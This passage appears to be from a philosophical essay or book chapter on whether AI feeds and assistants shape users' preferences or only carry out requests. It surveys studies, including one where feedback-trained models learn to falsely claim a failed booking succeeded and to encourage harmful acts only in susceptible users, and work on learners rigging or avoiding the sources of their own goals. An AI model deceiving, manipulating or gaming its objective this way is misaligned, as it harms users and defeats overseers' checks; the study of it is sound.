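### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues (2023) set out four features, or axes, that a definition of manipulation might use, so that people can say which ones they mean. They don't settle on a definition.

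A system has an *incentive* to influence someone if doing so would increase its reward in training. The site has an incentive to use a short countdown if this leads to more watch time. A language model can also pick up manipulative ways of talking without such an incentive, simply by learning to imitate novels and other text.

Carroll and colleagues define *intent* functionally. A system intends a behaviour if, in performing it, we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They emphasise that this isn't a claim about a machine's mind or moral status, and that designers remain responsible for what they build.

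They include intent partly because a system that is exploring can exploit someone by chance. Suppose the site tries random videos on new users to see what works, and one video covertly exploits the woman's loneliness. The site has an incentive to exploit her, and the video may harm her, but the site picked it at random. If the site then shows her similar videos every night because they work, it is easier to say that the site intends the effect.

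One definition of intent they cite, from a paper by Ashton on intent in algorithms, requires that the system had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. A feed that starts the second video because it predicts she will watch could meet all four conditions for the extra view. It probably wouldn't meet them for a lasting taste for late-night cookery videos, because an ordinary feed observes her clicks and may not predict her future tastes. It could therefore intend her choice without intending to change her taste. A system that modelled how her tastes would develop, and used that model to choose videos, could intend both.

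These conditions are hard to check when nobody can read a system's model of the world directly. Carroll and colleagues suggest studying the internal workings of AI systems, or using Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system adapts when people respond differently.

*Covertness* is the degree to which someone is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Asking her is an unreliable way to measure this, because she may misunderstand the system, and the question may prompt her to agree that the system influenced her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness. They call it persuasion when a person knows about an influence and meaningfully assents to it, and coercion when she knows but doesn't assent.

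Zaire's case is hard to fit into this division. She knows how the baby adverts work and doesn't agree to be influenced by them. But the same paper cites a definition of coercion as reducing someone's acceptable choices to one, and the adverts don't reduce her choices. Either manipulation can be overt, or we need another word for what the adverts do to her.

*Harm* raises the baseline problem again, because someone has to judge how well off the person would have been without the influence. An opt-out system for organ donors may do a lot of good, yet some people would still object that it harms potential donors by bypassing their deliberation. Counting all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid arguments about harm, but then a tutoring program would count as manipulating a student who had asked it to teach her mathematics.

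The same influence can score high on some axes and low on others. A visible countdown can score high on incentive and intent but low on covertness. A randomly chosen sad video can be covert and harmful without being intended. People who disagree about whether these are manipulation may therefore agree on everything the system did and disagree only about which axes the definition of manipulation should include.

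### Objective or effect in European law

The EU AI Act avoids some of this dispute because either an aim or a result can satisfy one of its conditions. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The system must do this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

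The words "or the effect" mean that a regulator needn't prove that anyone intended to distort behaviour. But the word "purposefully" seems to require intention for manipulative techniques. A company could argue that its engineers asked only for watch time and that no one purposely designed a technique to exploit tired people.

The European Commission's guidelines, published in February 2025, make that defence harder. They treat a technique as purposefully manipulative if its design or objective aim is to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. A system can fall under the ban because it learned such techniques in training, even if neither its provider nor the organisation using it intended this. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's courts have the final say on what the Act means. The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, state that the ban doesn't require the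 provider or user to intend the significant harm.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and since that August companies that break it have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover. Regulators and courts have therefore had little time to work out how much "purposefully" requires.

One late-night dumpling video would almost certainly not count as significant harm. Months of lost sleep might be a stronger case, but someone would still have to show that the system impaired the woman's ability to make informed decisions. That could be difficult if her tastes had gradually changed, because she might know what the site offers, be free to leave, and want to stay up. The Act refers to decisions that a person wouldn't otherwise have taken, and the site may have caused hundreds of them. But if it did so by changing what she wants, each decision could look informed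 when she made it.

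## Assistants that carry out requests and change minds

A man who is undecided about a planned cycle lane asks an AI assistant to help him finish a letter to his council about it. The assistant completes his sentences, more often with arguments for the lane than against it. He gets the letter he asked for, but he may also think better of the lane than he did before, though he never asked for that.

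### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether a writing assistant can change its users' views. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. Whenever the others paused, an assistant built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3 suggested how their text might continue. They could accept the suggestion word by word, ask for another or keep typing. Hidden instructions made the model argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

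The researchers had to repeat those instructions throughout the text because otherwise the model tended to go along with anyone who argued strongly for the other side. By default, it was more likely to help people say what they were already saying.

Independent judges then labelled every sentence. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that it is good for society, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Their stated opinions also differed. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the group with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. Opinions moved by 0.22 standard deviations towards the favourable view and 0.19 towards the critical view, which are small effects.

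Some paid participants probably accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. On a scale from −1 to 1, the opinions in the fastest writers' posts differed from those of the unaided group by 0.38, compared with 0.20 for people who took four to six minutes. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without suggested text, and about a quarter of them accepted no suggestions. Haste also explains the survey answers less well than the posts, because the survey offered no suggestions to accept.

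Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues followed this up in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* (2026). The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that, on a scale from 1 to 5, people who wrote with a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote without it. Roughly three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift, and that the suggestions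 had a stronger effect than reading ready-made arguments.

Science News reports that the shift also occurred among people who accepted no suggestions. This seems to count against the explanation that people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have just written, since accepting a suggestion should then matter more than seeing it. The people who accepted none probably disagreed with the assistant more than average to begin with, since Jakesch and colleagues found that people with opposing views accepted fewer suggestions. That would make the shift look smaller than it was. Perhaps a suggestion can change someone's view just by interrupting their train of thought and giving them a different point to consider.

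It is harder to tell whether anyone's wants changed. An opinion on whether the death penalty should be illegal partly reflects which laws a person prefers. But one suggestion in the study was that the death penalty violates the US Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Someone who changed their opinion for that reason had gained a belief, not necessarily a new want. Both studies measured opinions soon after the writing, so they don't show how long the shifts lasted.

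For the model, the shift in opinion was a side effect. It had no access to the survey answers, and it would have made the same suggestions even if those suggestions had turned everyone against its position. Only the researchers aimed to change opinions. A commercial assistant may change opinions without anyone intending it, because, as Jakesch and colleagues point out, a language model can be opinionated by accident.

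### Assistants trained on approval

If a developer trains an assistant on its users' reactions, and users give a thumbs up to answers that please them, the training can favour pleasing answers over useful ones. AI researchers call the resulting flattery and excessive agreement *sycophancy*. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the updated model flattered users.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied how far such training could go. They had a small, safety-trained language model talk to users simulated by other language models, which gave it a thumbs up or down. They then retrained the model on those ratings and repeated the cycle.

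In one setting, a user asked the model to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs down if the model admitted the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. So a booking assistant can fail to book the ticket and still earn approval if the user stops wanting it.

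In another setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved when it encouraged them. The model learned to give this encouragement within a few rounds of training. Most people seeking help probably wouldn't reward it, so the researchers made only some of the users receptive to it. Even when only 2% of users were receptive, the model learned to recognise them from what they said about themselves, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else proper advice.

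An example with invented numbers shows why training favours this. Suppose 60% of ordinary users approve of sound advice and 20% approve of encouragement, while the figures for the susceptible 2% are 30% and 90%. The approval rates for three policies are:

sound advice for all = 0.98 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.594

encouragement for all = 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.214

encouragement for the susceptible only = 0.98 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.606

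The third policy gains only about one extra thumbs up per hundred conversations, but the score does not penalize it. A developer who looked at average behaviour would hardly notice it. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

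The simulated drug users already wanted drugs, so the model didn't need to change their desires. It encouraged a desire that a real person might wish to be rid of. The researchers' third setting comes closer to changing someone. Its users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. This was goal-directed influence on what people did, since training would not have rewarded it if smoking had lowered users' ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

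When the researchers had the therapist model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified its encouragement as good for the user. They warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. It would therefore be unwise to clear an assistant of manipulation because its stated reasons are kind, or to treat an occasional scheming remark as proof of intent.

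No real people took part. Williams and colleagues reply that their result needs only a small minority of real users who reward harmful answers. Such a minority probably exists, but a company's training might not pick it out among millions of people whose ratings are erratic. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, training was unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much, so the work is not evidence that assistants learn to reshape people's tastes over months.

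### What people ask Claude to decide

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, other copies of Claude read the conversations and looked for three ways in which a conversation could weaken a person's judgment. It could distort her beliefs about reality, replace her value judgments with the assistant's, or lead her to act against her values.

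Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. The assistant seldom invented falsehoods and more often agreed with what users already suspected, for instance that colleagues and government agencies were conspiring against them. Users then built on its agreement.

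Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions against a user's values in 0.018%. Some of the latter involved people who had asked Claude to write a message to a partner or relative, sent it, and regretted it at once. "It wasn't me" was a typical reaction. In those cases the assistant did exactly what the users asked, and their values seem not to have changed, since they regretted sending the message.

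The researchers detected no case in that week's data where someone's value judgments had changed in a way that wasn't authentic to them. This category is the closest to a change in wants, but their method was least likely to catch it because it relied on users recognising the change and mentioning it in the same conversation. A woman who had come to share Claude's view of what a good marriage requires would have no reason to complain. The researchers couldn't follow people from one conversation to the next. They also couldn't compare them with similar people who hadn't used Claude, so even the distorted beliefs may partly have existed beforehand.

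In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Conversations in which people seemed to have adopted a false belief were also rated above average, while those in which they had acted against their values were rated below it. User ratings therefore seem to be a poor way to detect the changes that people don't notice in themselves.

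Training may not always reward such answers, however. Developers often train an assistant with a *preference model*, which predicts which answer people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and scored them with a preference model. Picking the answers it scored highest neither raised nor lowered the rate of such answers by much. This preference model had been trained to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, so it rewarded taking over a user's judgment less than users' approval alone would suggest.

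### Persuasion on purpose

An assistant can also change people's minds at someone else's request, as when a campaign asks it to win over voters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than the unrelated chat did, and AI models raised it by about 13 points more. The debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they raised agreement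 by 9.7 points, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote replies of almost 300 words nearly instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to a human pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Earlier work by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) also linked persuasion to the number of checkable claims. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

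This suggests that the conversations worked mainly by changing beliefs. Someone persuaded by false claims may support a policy that doesn't serve her aims.

The fourth experiment measured whether people acted, by donating to charity. After a conversation with Claude or with one of 18 professional fundraisers, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers told Claude to explain what donations achieve in practice. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a fundraiser raised the average donation by 6.6p and talking to Claude raised it by 21.3p.

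In September 2026, the researchers contacted everyone again. The policy figures below come from the 2,782 people who answered again, 5 to 10 months later. People from the donation experiment got another £1 about 4.5 months after their conversation.

| Effect compared with an unrelated chat | Straight afterwards | Months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI, agreement with a policy | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
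| Humans, agreement with a policy | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not distinguishable from zero |
| AI, donation | 21.3p | Not detectable |
| Fundraisers, donation | 6.6p | Not detectable |

If the conversations had made people care much more about the charity's work, they would probably have given somewhat more of the second £1 too. The simplest reading is that Claude changed what people did that day without changing what they wanted for long. But the follow-up could have missed a small effect, and someone who still cared about children abroad might have set up a donation to another charity.

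The lasting 1.9-point change in agreement came from a single chat of about 15 minutes. People may talk to an assistant every day for years, and Hackenburg and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or add to the effect. The participants had also agreed to take part in a paid study, whereas in ordinary life many people would leave the chat.

### Feeds that take instructions

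Feeds have begun to take requests, even as assistants turn out to influence their users. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows people the topics it has inferred they like and lets them ask for more or less of each. YouTube has announced feeds that Google's Gemini model builds from a written description, such as a request for 30-to-40-minute podcasts for the commute. According to HotNews' *Rețelele sociale vor să ne facă un „cadou”*, these feeds are separate from the normal home page and available only in the United States so far. On Threads, people can address the algorithm in a public post that begins "Dear Algo". Since October 2026, Facebook has used a language model to interpret interests and complaints that users describe in their own words.

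Instagram's version resembles Ashton and Franklin's suggestion that a system should show people the preferences it has inferred and let them disagree. The important question is how much their disagreement counts. Meta says that Facebook combines instructions with existing signals, as Trattner (2026), a researcher on news recommenders, reports in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?* The simplest way to combine them would be to add them up:

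score = predicted engagement + *w* × match with the request

Here *w* is the weight that the platform gives to requests. Suppose the man whose feed made him a chess fan decides that he has had enough and asks for news instead of chess. The match is 1 for news and −1 for chess. His predicted engagement is still 0.9 for chess and 0.3 for news, as it was in June. The results depend on the weight and on what he does next:

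| Situation | Chess score | News score |
|---|---|---|
| Low weight, *w* = 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Higher weight, *w* = 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Higher weight, after he skips the news for a week and its predicted engagement falls to 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

With the low weight, the feed still shows chess first despite his request. With the higher weight, it follows the request until his behaviour outweighs it. Chess then returns even though he never withdrew the request, and he may not find out why. A platform could instead remove chess before it scores anything, and then chess would not return however much news he skipped.

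Trattner thinks people should be able to choose between these. He describes someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness because a friend may have it. The friend turns out to be fine, but the feed still shows material about the illness. He argues that a request to drop a subject should have a stated scope and duration, and that reading one related article shouldn't cancel it. A softer request to see less of something could stay open to revision. TikTok, for example, says that its topic controls don't remove a subject entirely.

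Platforms can reasonably defend using behaviour as well as requests, because people ask for what they think they ought to watch. HotNews gives the example of someone who requests long video essays on sociology, comes home tired, wants something light and switches back to the ordinary feed. Platforms could then say that people prefer the feeds that platforms designed.

That would be too quick, because the tired viewer might be glad of a feed that kept to the essays, or he might decide that he doesn't care for sociology after all. A feed that follows what he watches without telling him makes that decision for him, when it could ask him instead.

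European law requires less than Trattner wants. The Digital Services Act requires the platforms it covers to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and how users can influence them. Very large platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Neither rule sets a minimum time for a user's correction to last.

The philosopher Seth Lazar and colleagues have proposed a more thorough change, in which language model agents would select content according to preferences and values that people state in ordinary language, instead of using clicks as a proxy. This would suit people who know what they want and can put it into words, but many would need help, and an agent that helps people write down their values is a writing assistant. If it suggests some endings to "I'd like to see more" more often than others, the experiments on opinionated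 assistants suggest that some people will come to agree with it. The participants in those experiments weren't describing their own values, though, which may be harder to shift than an opinion on standardised testing, or easier if the person has never tried to state them.

### Two descriptions of the same system

A calculator only carries out requests, but many systems also change what their users want. The assistant that helps the man with his letter to the council does what he asks, and it may also change which street plan he prefers. A feed that stops showing him chess because he asked it to is carrying out a request, even if its other choices are giving him a taste for cookery. For assistants and feeds in general use, the two terms are better understood as describing aspects of what one system does.

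Some assistants and feeds may differ in kind, because the assistant ultimately serves the request and the feed ultimately serves engagement, but we can't tell this from a product's name or its everyday behavior. When the booking tool works, an assistant trained on approval and an assistant trained to book tickets both buy the ticket. When the tool fails, the one trained on approval changes the subject to the weather in New York. Similarly, a feed that obeys requests and a feed that uses them only to help predict engagement look identical until a user asks for one thing and clicks on another. Trattner suggests that auditors check whether a topic that someone has excluded comes back early, which would test whether the feed obeys requests.

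Such a test assumes that the request is a fair standard. Suppose the chess fan had never tired of the game and had typed "more chess, please" into his feed in June. It would have given him what he asked for and passed any audit, even though he wouldn't have made that request in January, before the feed showed him the first video about a cheating scandal.

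## Is shaping preferences a stronger form of agency?

When the chess fan asks for more chess and his feed supplies it, the feed meets a standard that it helped to set, whereas the booking assistant met a standard that the woman already had when she opened the app. Someone could argue that the feed is therefore more of an agent, based on its power over its users, its control over what counts as success, or the difficulty of representing a mind.

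### Power over what people want

In a passage that Social Theory Applied's *social theory and the problem of power pt 4 the 3rd dimension* (2013) quotes from his 1974 book on power, Steven Lukes suggests that no exercise of power ranks higher than giving other people the desires one would like them to have. An argument about agency can start from there:

1. Getting people to have the desires you want them to have is the highest exercise of power.
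2. Preference-shaping systems do this, and systems that only execute requests don't.
3. The more power a system exercises, the more of an agent it is.

If all three are true, shaping preferences is a stronger form of agency than executing requests.

Influence over desires might rank highest because it can remove the need for force. A baker who forces a town to buy his bread has to keep a guard outside every other bakery, but he can send the guards home if people come to prefer his bread. However, a guard can also stop a purchase that no advert would prevent. Understanding Society suggests that Lukes's "dimensions" of power are more like tools than quantities, and which tool works best depends on the job. Lukes could answer that people who face a guard know what they are missing and can organise against him, while people whose desires have been changed have no grievance to organise around.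 That is a good reason to fear changing people's desires, but it ranks methods by how hard they are to resist, which may have little to do with how much agency they require.

Lukes also means something narrower than preference change in general. In *Nobody to Shoot?*, a debate about power (Hayward and Lukes, 2012), he describes this form of power as influencing people's desires, beliefs and judgments in ways that work against their interests. Under this definition, the man who is glad he plays chess may not be subject to it at all.

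Most feeds also probably don't aim to create the particular desires they give people. *power and luck* (2012) quotes the political philosopher Brian Barry, who defined power as the ability to change outcomes in the direction one desires, and luck as the probability of getting what one wants without trying. A maker of chess sets would be lucky if a feed it had nothing to do with turned a million viewers into chess fans. The maker would have power only to the extent that trying made this more likely. A feed that creates chess fans as a side effect has no preferred outcome, so on Barry's definitions it is neither powerful nor lucky. A feed whose influence is goal-directed comes closer to having power, if an objective can stand in for a desire.

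Lukes has a broader view of power than Barry. He thinks agents can have power they never use and power whose effects they don't intend, and that they can exercise power by failing to act, so side effects could count again. But he attributes power only to individual or collective agents who could have acted otherwise. We would therefore have to show that the feed is such an agent before crediting it with power, and we couldn't use its power as evidence of its agency.

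The political theorist Clarissa Hayward thinks power can also lie in structures, such as laws and norms. One of her examples is a mortgage programme that the US Federal Housing Administration began in the 1930s. Until the early 1960s, less than 2% of the mortgages the agency insured went to African Americans. It insured loans to white families on condition that they bought homes in racially exclusive areas, which gave them new interests, such as protecting the value of those homes. The agency no longer discriminates, but Hayward argues that people pursuing these interests still keep poorer and Black families out of many suburbs. The officials who designed the programme exercised power in the ordinary way, but decades later their rules still affect what people want and do, without any current official needing to direct it.

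If Hayward is right, power over people's wants can persist with no agent exercising it, so power is a poor measure of agency. Only agents have power if Lukes is right, and the argument from power to agency then assumes part of its conclusion. *Re-structuring Power* (Bates, 2010) criticises both for not fully showing how power is present in structure and agency together. A combined account might be better than either, but it would still have to separate an agent's contribution to an effect from that of its surroundings.

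Even among people, who are clearly agents, having more power doesn't mean showing more agency. A prisoner who spends two years planning an escape has little power but shows a great deal of agency. An heir who owns a newspaper and never opens it has power over what its readers want, but hardly acts at all. The best objection is that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents partly on efficacy, so a system that changes what millions of people want has more agency in that respect. That is fair, but a system that runs a power station might rate as highly for efficacy without changing anyone's preferences.

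### Moving the target

A system that can change what its user wants can change the standard the user judges it by, while a system that only carries out requests has to meet the standard it is given. If choosing goals takes more agency than choosing how to reach them, the first system seems to be the stronger agent. Similarly, an employee who can rewrite her own targets has more say over her work than one who can only decide how to meet them.

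*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows how a system that is still learning its goal while acting on what it has learned could change the standard it is judged by. In the main example, a child is torn between banking and medicine and will treat either parent's answer as final. Banking is easier to succeed in, so she gets 10 points if her goal turns out to be banking and 1 point if it is medicine. Her mother will say "banker" and her father will say "doctor". If she knows this, she can pick her own goal by deciding whom to ask.

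Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the learner's actions can change which goal it should expect to learn. The consequences can be odd. Suppose that asking the mother costs the child 1 point, whatever her goal turns out to be:

| Whom she asks | Score if banking is the goal | Score if medicine is the goal | Goal she learns | Score she counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banking | 9 |
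| Father | 10 | 1 | Medicine | 1 |

Asking her father is better by either standard. But a child who wants the highest score by the standard she ends up with will ask her mother, because that gives her a score of 9 instead of 1.

A learner can also protect an easy goal by not asking. Armstrong and colleagues ran a simulation in which a robot took the child's place and both parents would have said "doctor" if asked. The robot learned to avoid them. Without an answer, it treated the two careers as equally likely to be right and went straight for the banker's money, which it valued at 4.9 points. It scored −0.1 by the standard its parents would have given it. Another robot, which had to follow the mother's answer whether or not it asked her, went for the doctor's stethoscope and scored 0.9.

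Some learners can't make any goal more likely overall but can still reverse which goal they end up with in each situation. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and the program's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals, so that its goal when playing white is for black to win, and vice versa. Each side would still have a 50% chance of being the one the program tries to help, but the program would now always be trying to lose, which is much easier.

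A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts that the learner can't affect. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to an envelope with a goal written inside. If a system has to pursue the goal that was in the envelope an hour ago, it can find out what that goal was but can't change it. If it has to pursue whatever goal will be in the envelope in an hour, it can replace the goal with an easy one. If it has to pursue the goal that people would have put there had they never switched it on, it gains nothing by changing what's in the envelope.

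This work supports the claim that a system can gain by changing its target, but it gives much less support to the claim that preference-shaping systems are the ones that do so. The parents' opinions never change in these examples. Similarly, an assistant that serves a couple could ask the partner who is easier to please, without changing what either partner wants. A defender of the second claim could reply that persuading the mother to say "banker" would also rig the answer, and Armstrong and colleagues do worry that systems could manipulate the people they learn from. So changing what someone wants is one way to change the target, but there are others.

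A feed trained on watch time can't change its own objective. It can change what a man wants by turning him into a chess fan, but its developers still score it by how many minutes he watches. From the company's point of view, the feed is carrying out a standing request to keep people watching, and it can't change that request any more than the booking assistant can change the woman's.

A deeper problem with treating target-moving as control over ends is that the change of goal can itself be a means to a high score. The child picks banking because 10 points beat 1, and she didn't choose to compare goals by points. A student may likewise choose a subject partly because she expects to do well in it, and we still say that she chose her own path. But she can ask herself whether doing well is a good enough reason and decide that it isn't. The robot in the simulation can't question its scoring rule.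 A system that could do so would have a better claim to a higher form of agency, whether it shaped people's preferences or carried out their requests.

Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if humans can modify it while the system runs. This applies as much to an assistant that accepts corrections as to a feed. The ability to change the target therefore doesn't separate the two kinds of system very well. It may be most worrying in assistants, since they are supposed to learn their targets from us.

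### Does steering people require a model of them?

The remaining argument is about what goes on inside the system:

1. A system can't steer people's wants unless it represents them.
2. It is harder to represent a mind than to represent things like trains and fares.
3. A system that acts on a more demanding model has more agency.

There is a mathematical result that seems to support the need for a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider a system that pursues many different goals in the same environment, including goals made up of several steps. They prove that anyone who can observe how such a system acts on each goal can recover a *world model* from its policy, meaning an estimate of how likely each action is to lead to each result. The error in each estimate is at most

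√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

where *P* is the true probability, *n* is the largest number of subgoals the system can handle in a row, and *δ* is how far it may fall short of the best possible success rate.

Their method gives the system a choice between two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. For instance, we might tell a feed to get a viewer either to pick chess on most of the next ten evenings or to pick news on most of them. A competent feed will usually pursue the more achievable goal, so we can learn from its choice how the viewer responds. Suppose a chess video has a 50% chance of making him pick chess the next day, and *δ* is 0.1. If the feed can only handle 3 subgoals in a row, the formula gives an error bound of 0.53, which is useless because no guess about a 50% chance could be wrong by more than 0.5. If it can handle 51, the error is at most 0.11.

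The proof assumes that the system can see the whole state of its environment, but nobody can see a person's wants directly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly visible environments and to systems that act partly at random, though the model recovered from a randomised system is less accurate. So a system that can steer people towards many different tastes over many steps would probably contain something like a model of how tastes change.

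But most feeds have one objective, so they are not general in this sense. Richens and colleagues also prove that the choices of a system that pursues only immediate results needn't reveal any useful model, even if it chooses perfectly. And it is easy to construct a system that steers people's wants without representing them. Imagine a feed with just two settings, one heavy on news and one heavy on chess. It assigns 20,000 new users to the settings at random, waits six months, and compares how much each group now watches:

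| How people respond to chess | News setting | Chess setting | What the feed does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| They become fans and watch more | 40 minutes a day | 46 minutes a day | Puts everyone on chess |
| They become fans and watch less | 40 minutes a day | 35 minutes a day | Puts everyone on news |

The feed's influence is goal-directed because it gives people a taste for chess only when that taste increases viewing. But it stores only two averages, and neither represents what anyone wants. The 46-minute figure would look the same if it came from better-made chess videos rather than a new taste for chess.

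People's tastes helped to produce the averages, but that doesn't mean the averages represent those tastes, even implicitly, any more than a farmer's record of his harvests contains a model of the weather. The premise is easier to defend if it is restricted to flexible steering. The two-setting feed couldn't get one particular man interested in opera by Christmas on request, and a system that could do this for any person and any interest would probably need a model of minds. But such systems are much rarer than feeds that shape preferences.

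Both shaping preferences and carrying out requests can take a simple model or a demanding one, depending on the task. This is true even if minds are harder to represent than other things, because a system that carries out requests often has to represent minds too. When the woman asked for "a cheap flat", the assistant had to work out what she meant, what she would put up with and what she had forgotten to mention. Some tastes, on the other hand, are easy to shift. The office coffee drinker came to like coffee by drinking it every day.

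### Large effects without agency, and agency without such effects

Something can greatly change what people want without having any agency. Nicotine can make a person want cigarettes for decades, but it has no aims and would act on the body in the same way even if smokers' cravings faded. By the test that Kenton and colleagues propose, it isn't an agent. A bus stop poster that gives a commuter a taste for almond croissants isn't one either. If the poster put people off croissants, the bakery might take it down, but the poster itself wouldn't change.

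The reverse is also possible. A manager asks an AI agent to find out why her company's payroll system is underpaying night staff. Over two days, the agent reads the code, forms a theory, tests it, finds it was wrong, and eventually traces the error to how the system handles shifts that cross midnight. It fixes the fault and checks the fix against last year's payslips. The agent's work doesn't change what the manager wants, which is for her staff to be paid correctly.

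A defender of the stronger claim could fairly object that nobody thought nicotine was an agent, since the claim was about systems that aim to change what people want. The two-setting feed does have such an aim, at least in the sense that it would change course if people responded differently, and it pursues that aim by comparing two numbers every six months. But the payroll agent also has an aim, and it makes hundreds of choices in pursuit of it and revises its plan when the evidence goes against it. It would be strange to call the feed the stronger agent because its two numbers depend on human tastes.

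The defender might weaken the claim further and say that aimed influence on preferences takes more agency when everything else is equal. The extra agency can't consist of longer planning, a better model or more flexibility, since we have assumed that those are equal. It might consist of a larger effect on the world, but then any equally large effect would add as much agency. Influence on preferences seems to matter for some reason other than adding to a system's total agency.

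### A different kind of agency?

Aimed influence on preferences may be a different kind of agency rather than a higher degree of it. If the assistant buys the wrong ticket, the woman can compare the ticket with what she asked for. If the payroll agent fakes its tests, a genuine test will still expose the fault. But if a system deliberately changes what someone wants, the change also affects the judgment that person would use to assess it. The more completely the system succeeds, the less that person's approval counts as independent evidence that it did well.

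People can object to an attempt to change what they want, agree to it, or take part in it, and how they would respond matters to whether anyone should be doing it. Hayward (2006), in *On power and responsibility*, proposes judging power relations by how far they enable the people they affect to help shape and reshape them. It makes sense to ask this about the chess fan and his feed. A sceptic may say that the two kinds of system differ only in what they act on, as plumbers and electricians do, and that nobody thinks plumbers and electricians have different kinds of agency. That comparison fails because a pipe can't object or agree to what the plumber does and has no stake in how it is treated.

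The weaker claim, that shaping preferences is a distinct kind of agency, therefore holds in a modest form. The relation between the system and the person is distinctive, but a system doesn't need any special ability to stand in that relation, as the two-setting feed shows. The kinds can also overlap, as when an assistant helps a woman stop wanting cigarettes because she asked it to. The distinction is a reason to ask who chose the aim and who can still object, but it doesn't imply that the assistant became a more capable agent when she changed the subject from trains to cigarettes.

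### Is the company the agent?

The discussion so far has treated feeds and assistants as possible agents in their own right. Some people will think this is a mistake, because a company built the feed, chose its objective and can switch it off. On their view, the company shapes people's preferences and the feed is its tool.

This requires a company to be capable of agency, which isn't obvious, since it is made up of people who may disagree with each other. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organised group can be an agent if it has aims, forms a view of its circumstances and acts on both. They also argue that the group's view needn't match what most of its members think. For example, three directors might have agreed to launch a new feed if it will increase viewing and won't harm users:

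| Director | Will it increase viewing? | Is it safe for users? | Should we launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety | Yes | No | No |
| Engineering | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

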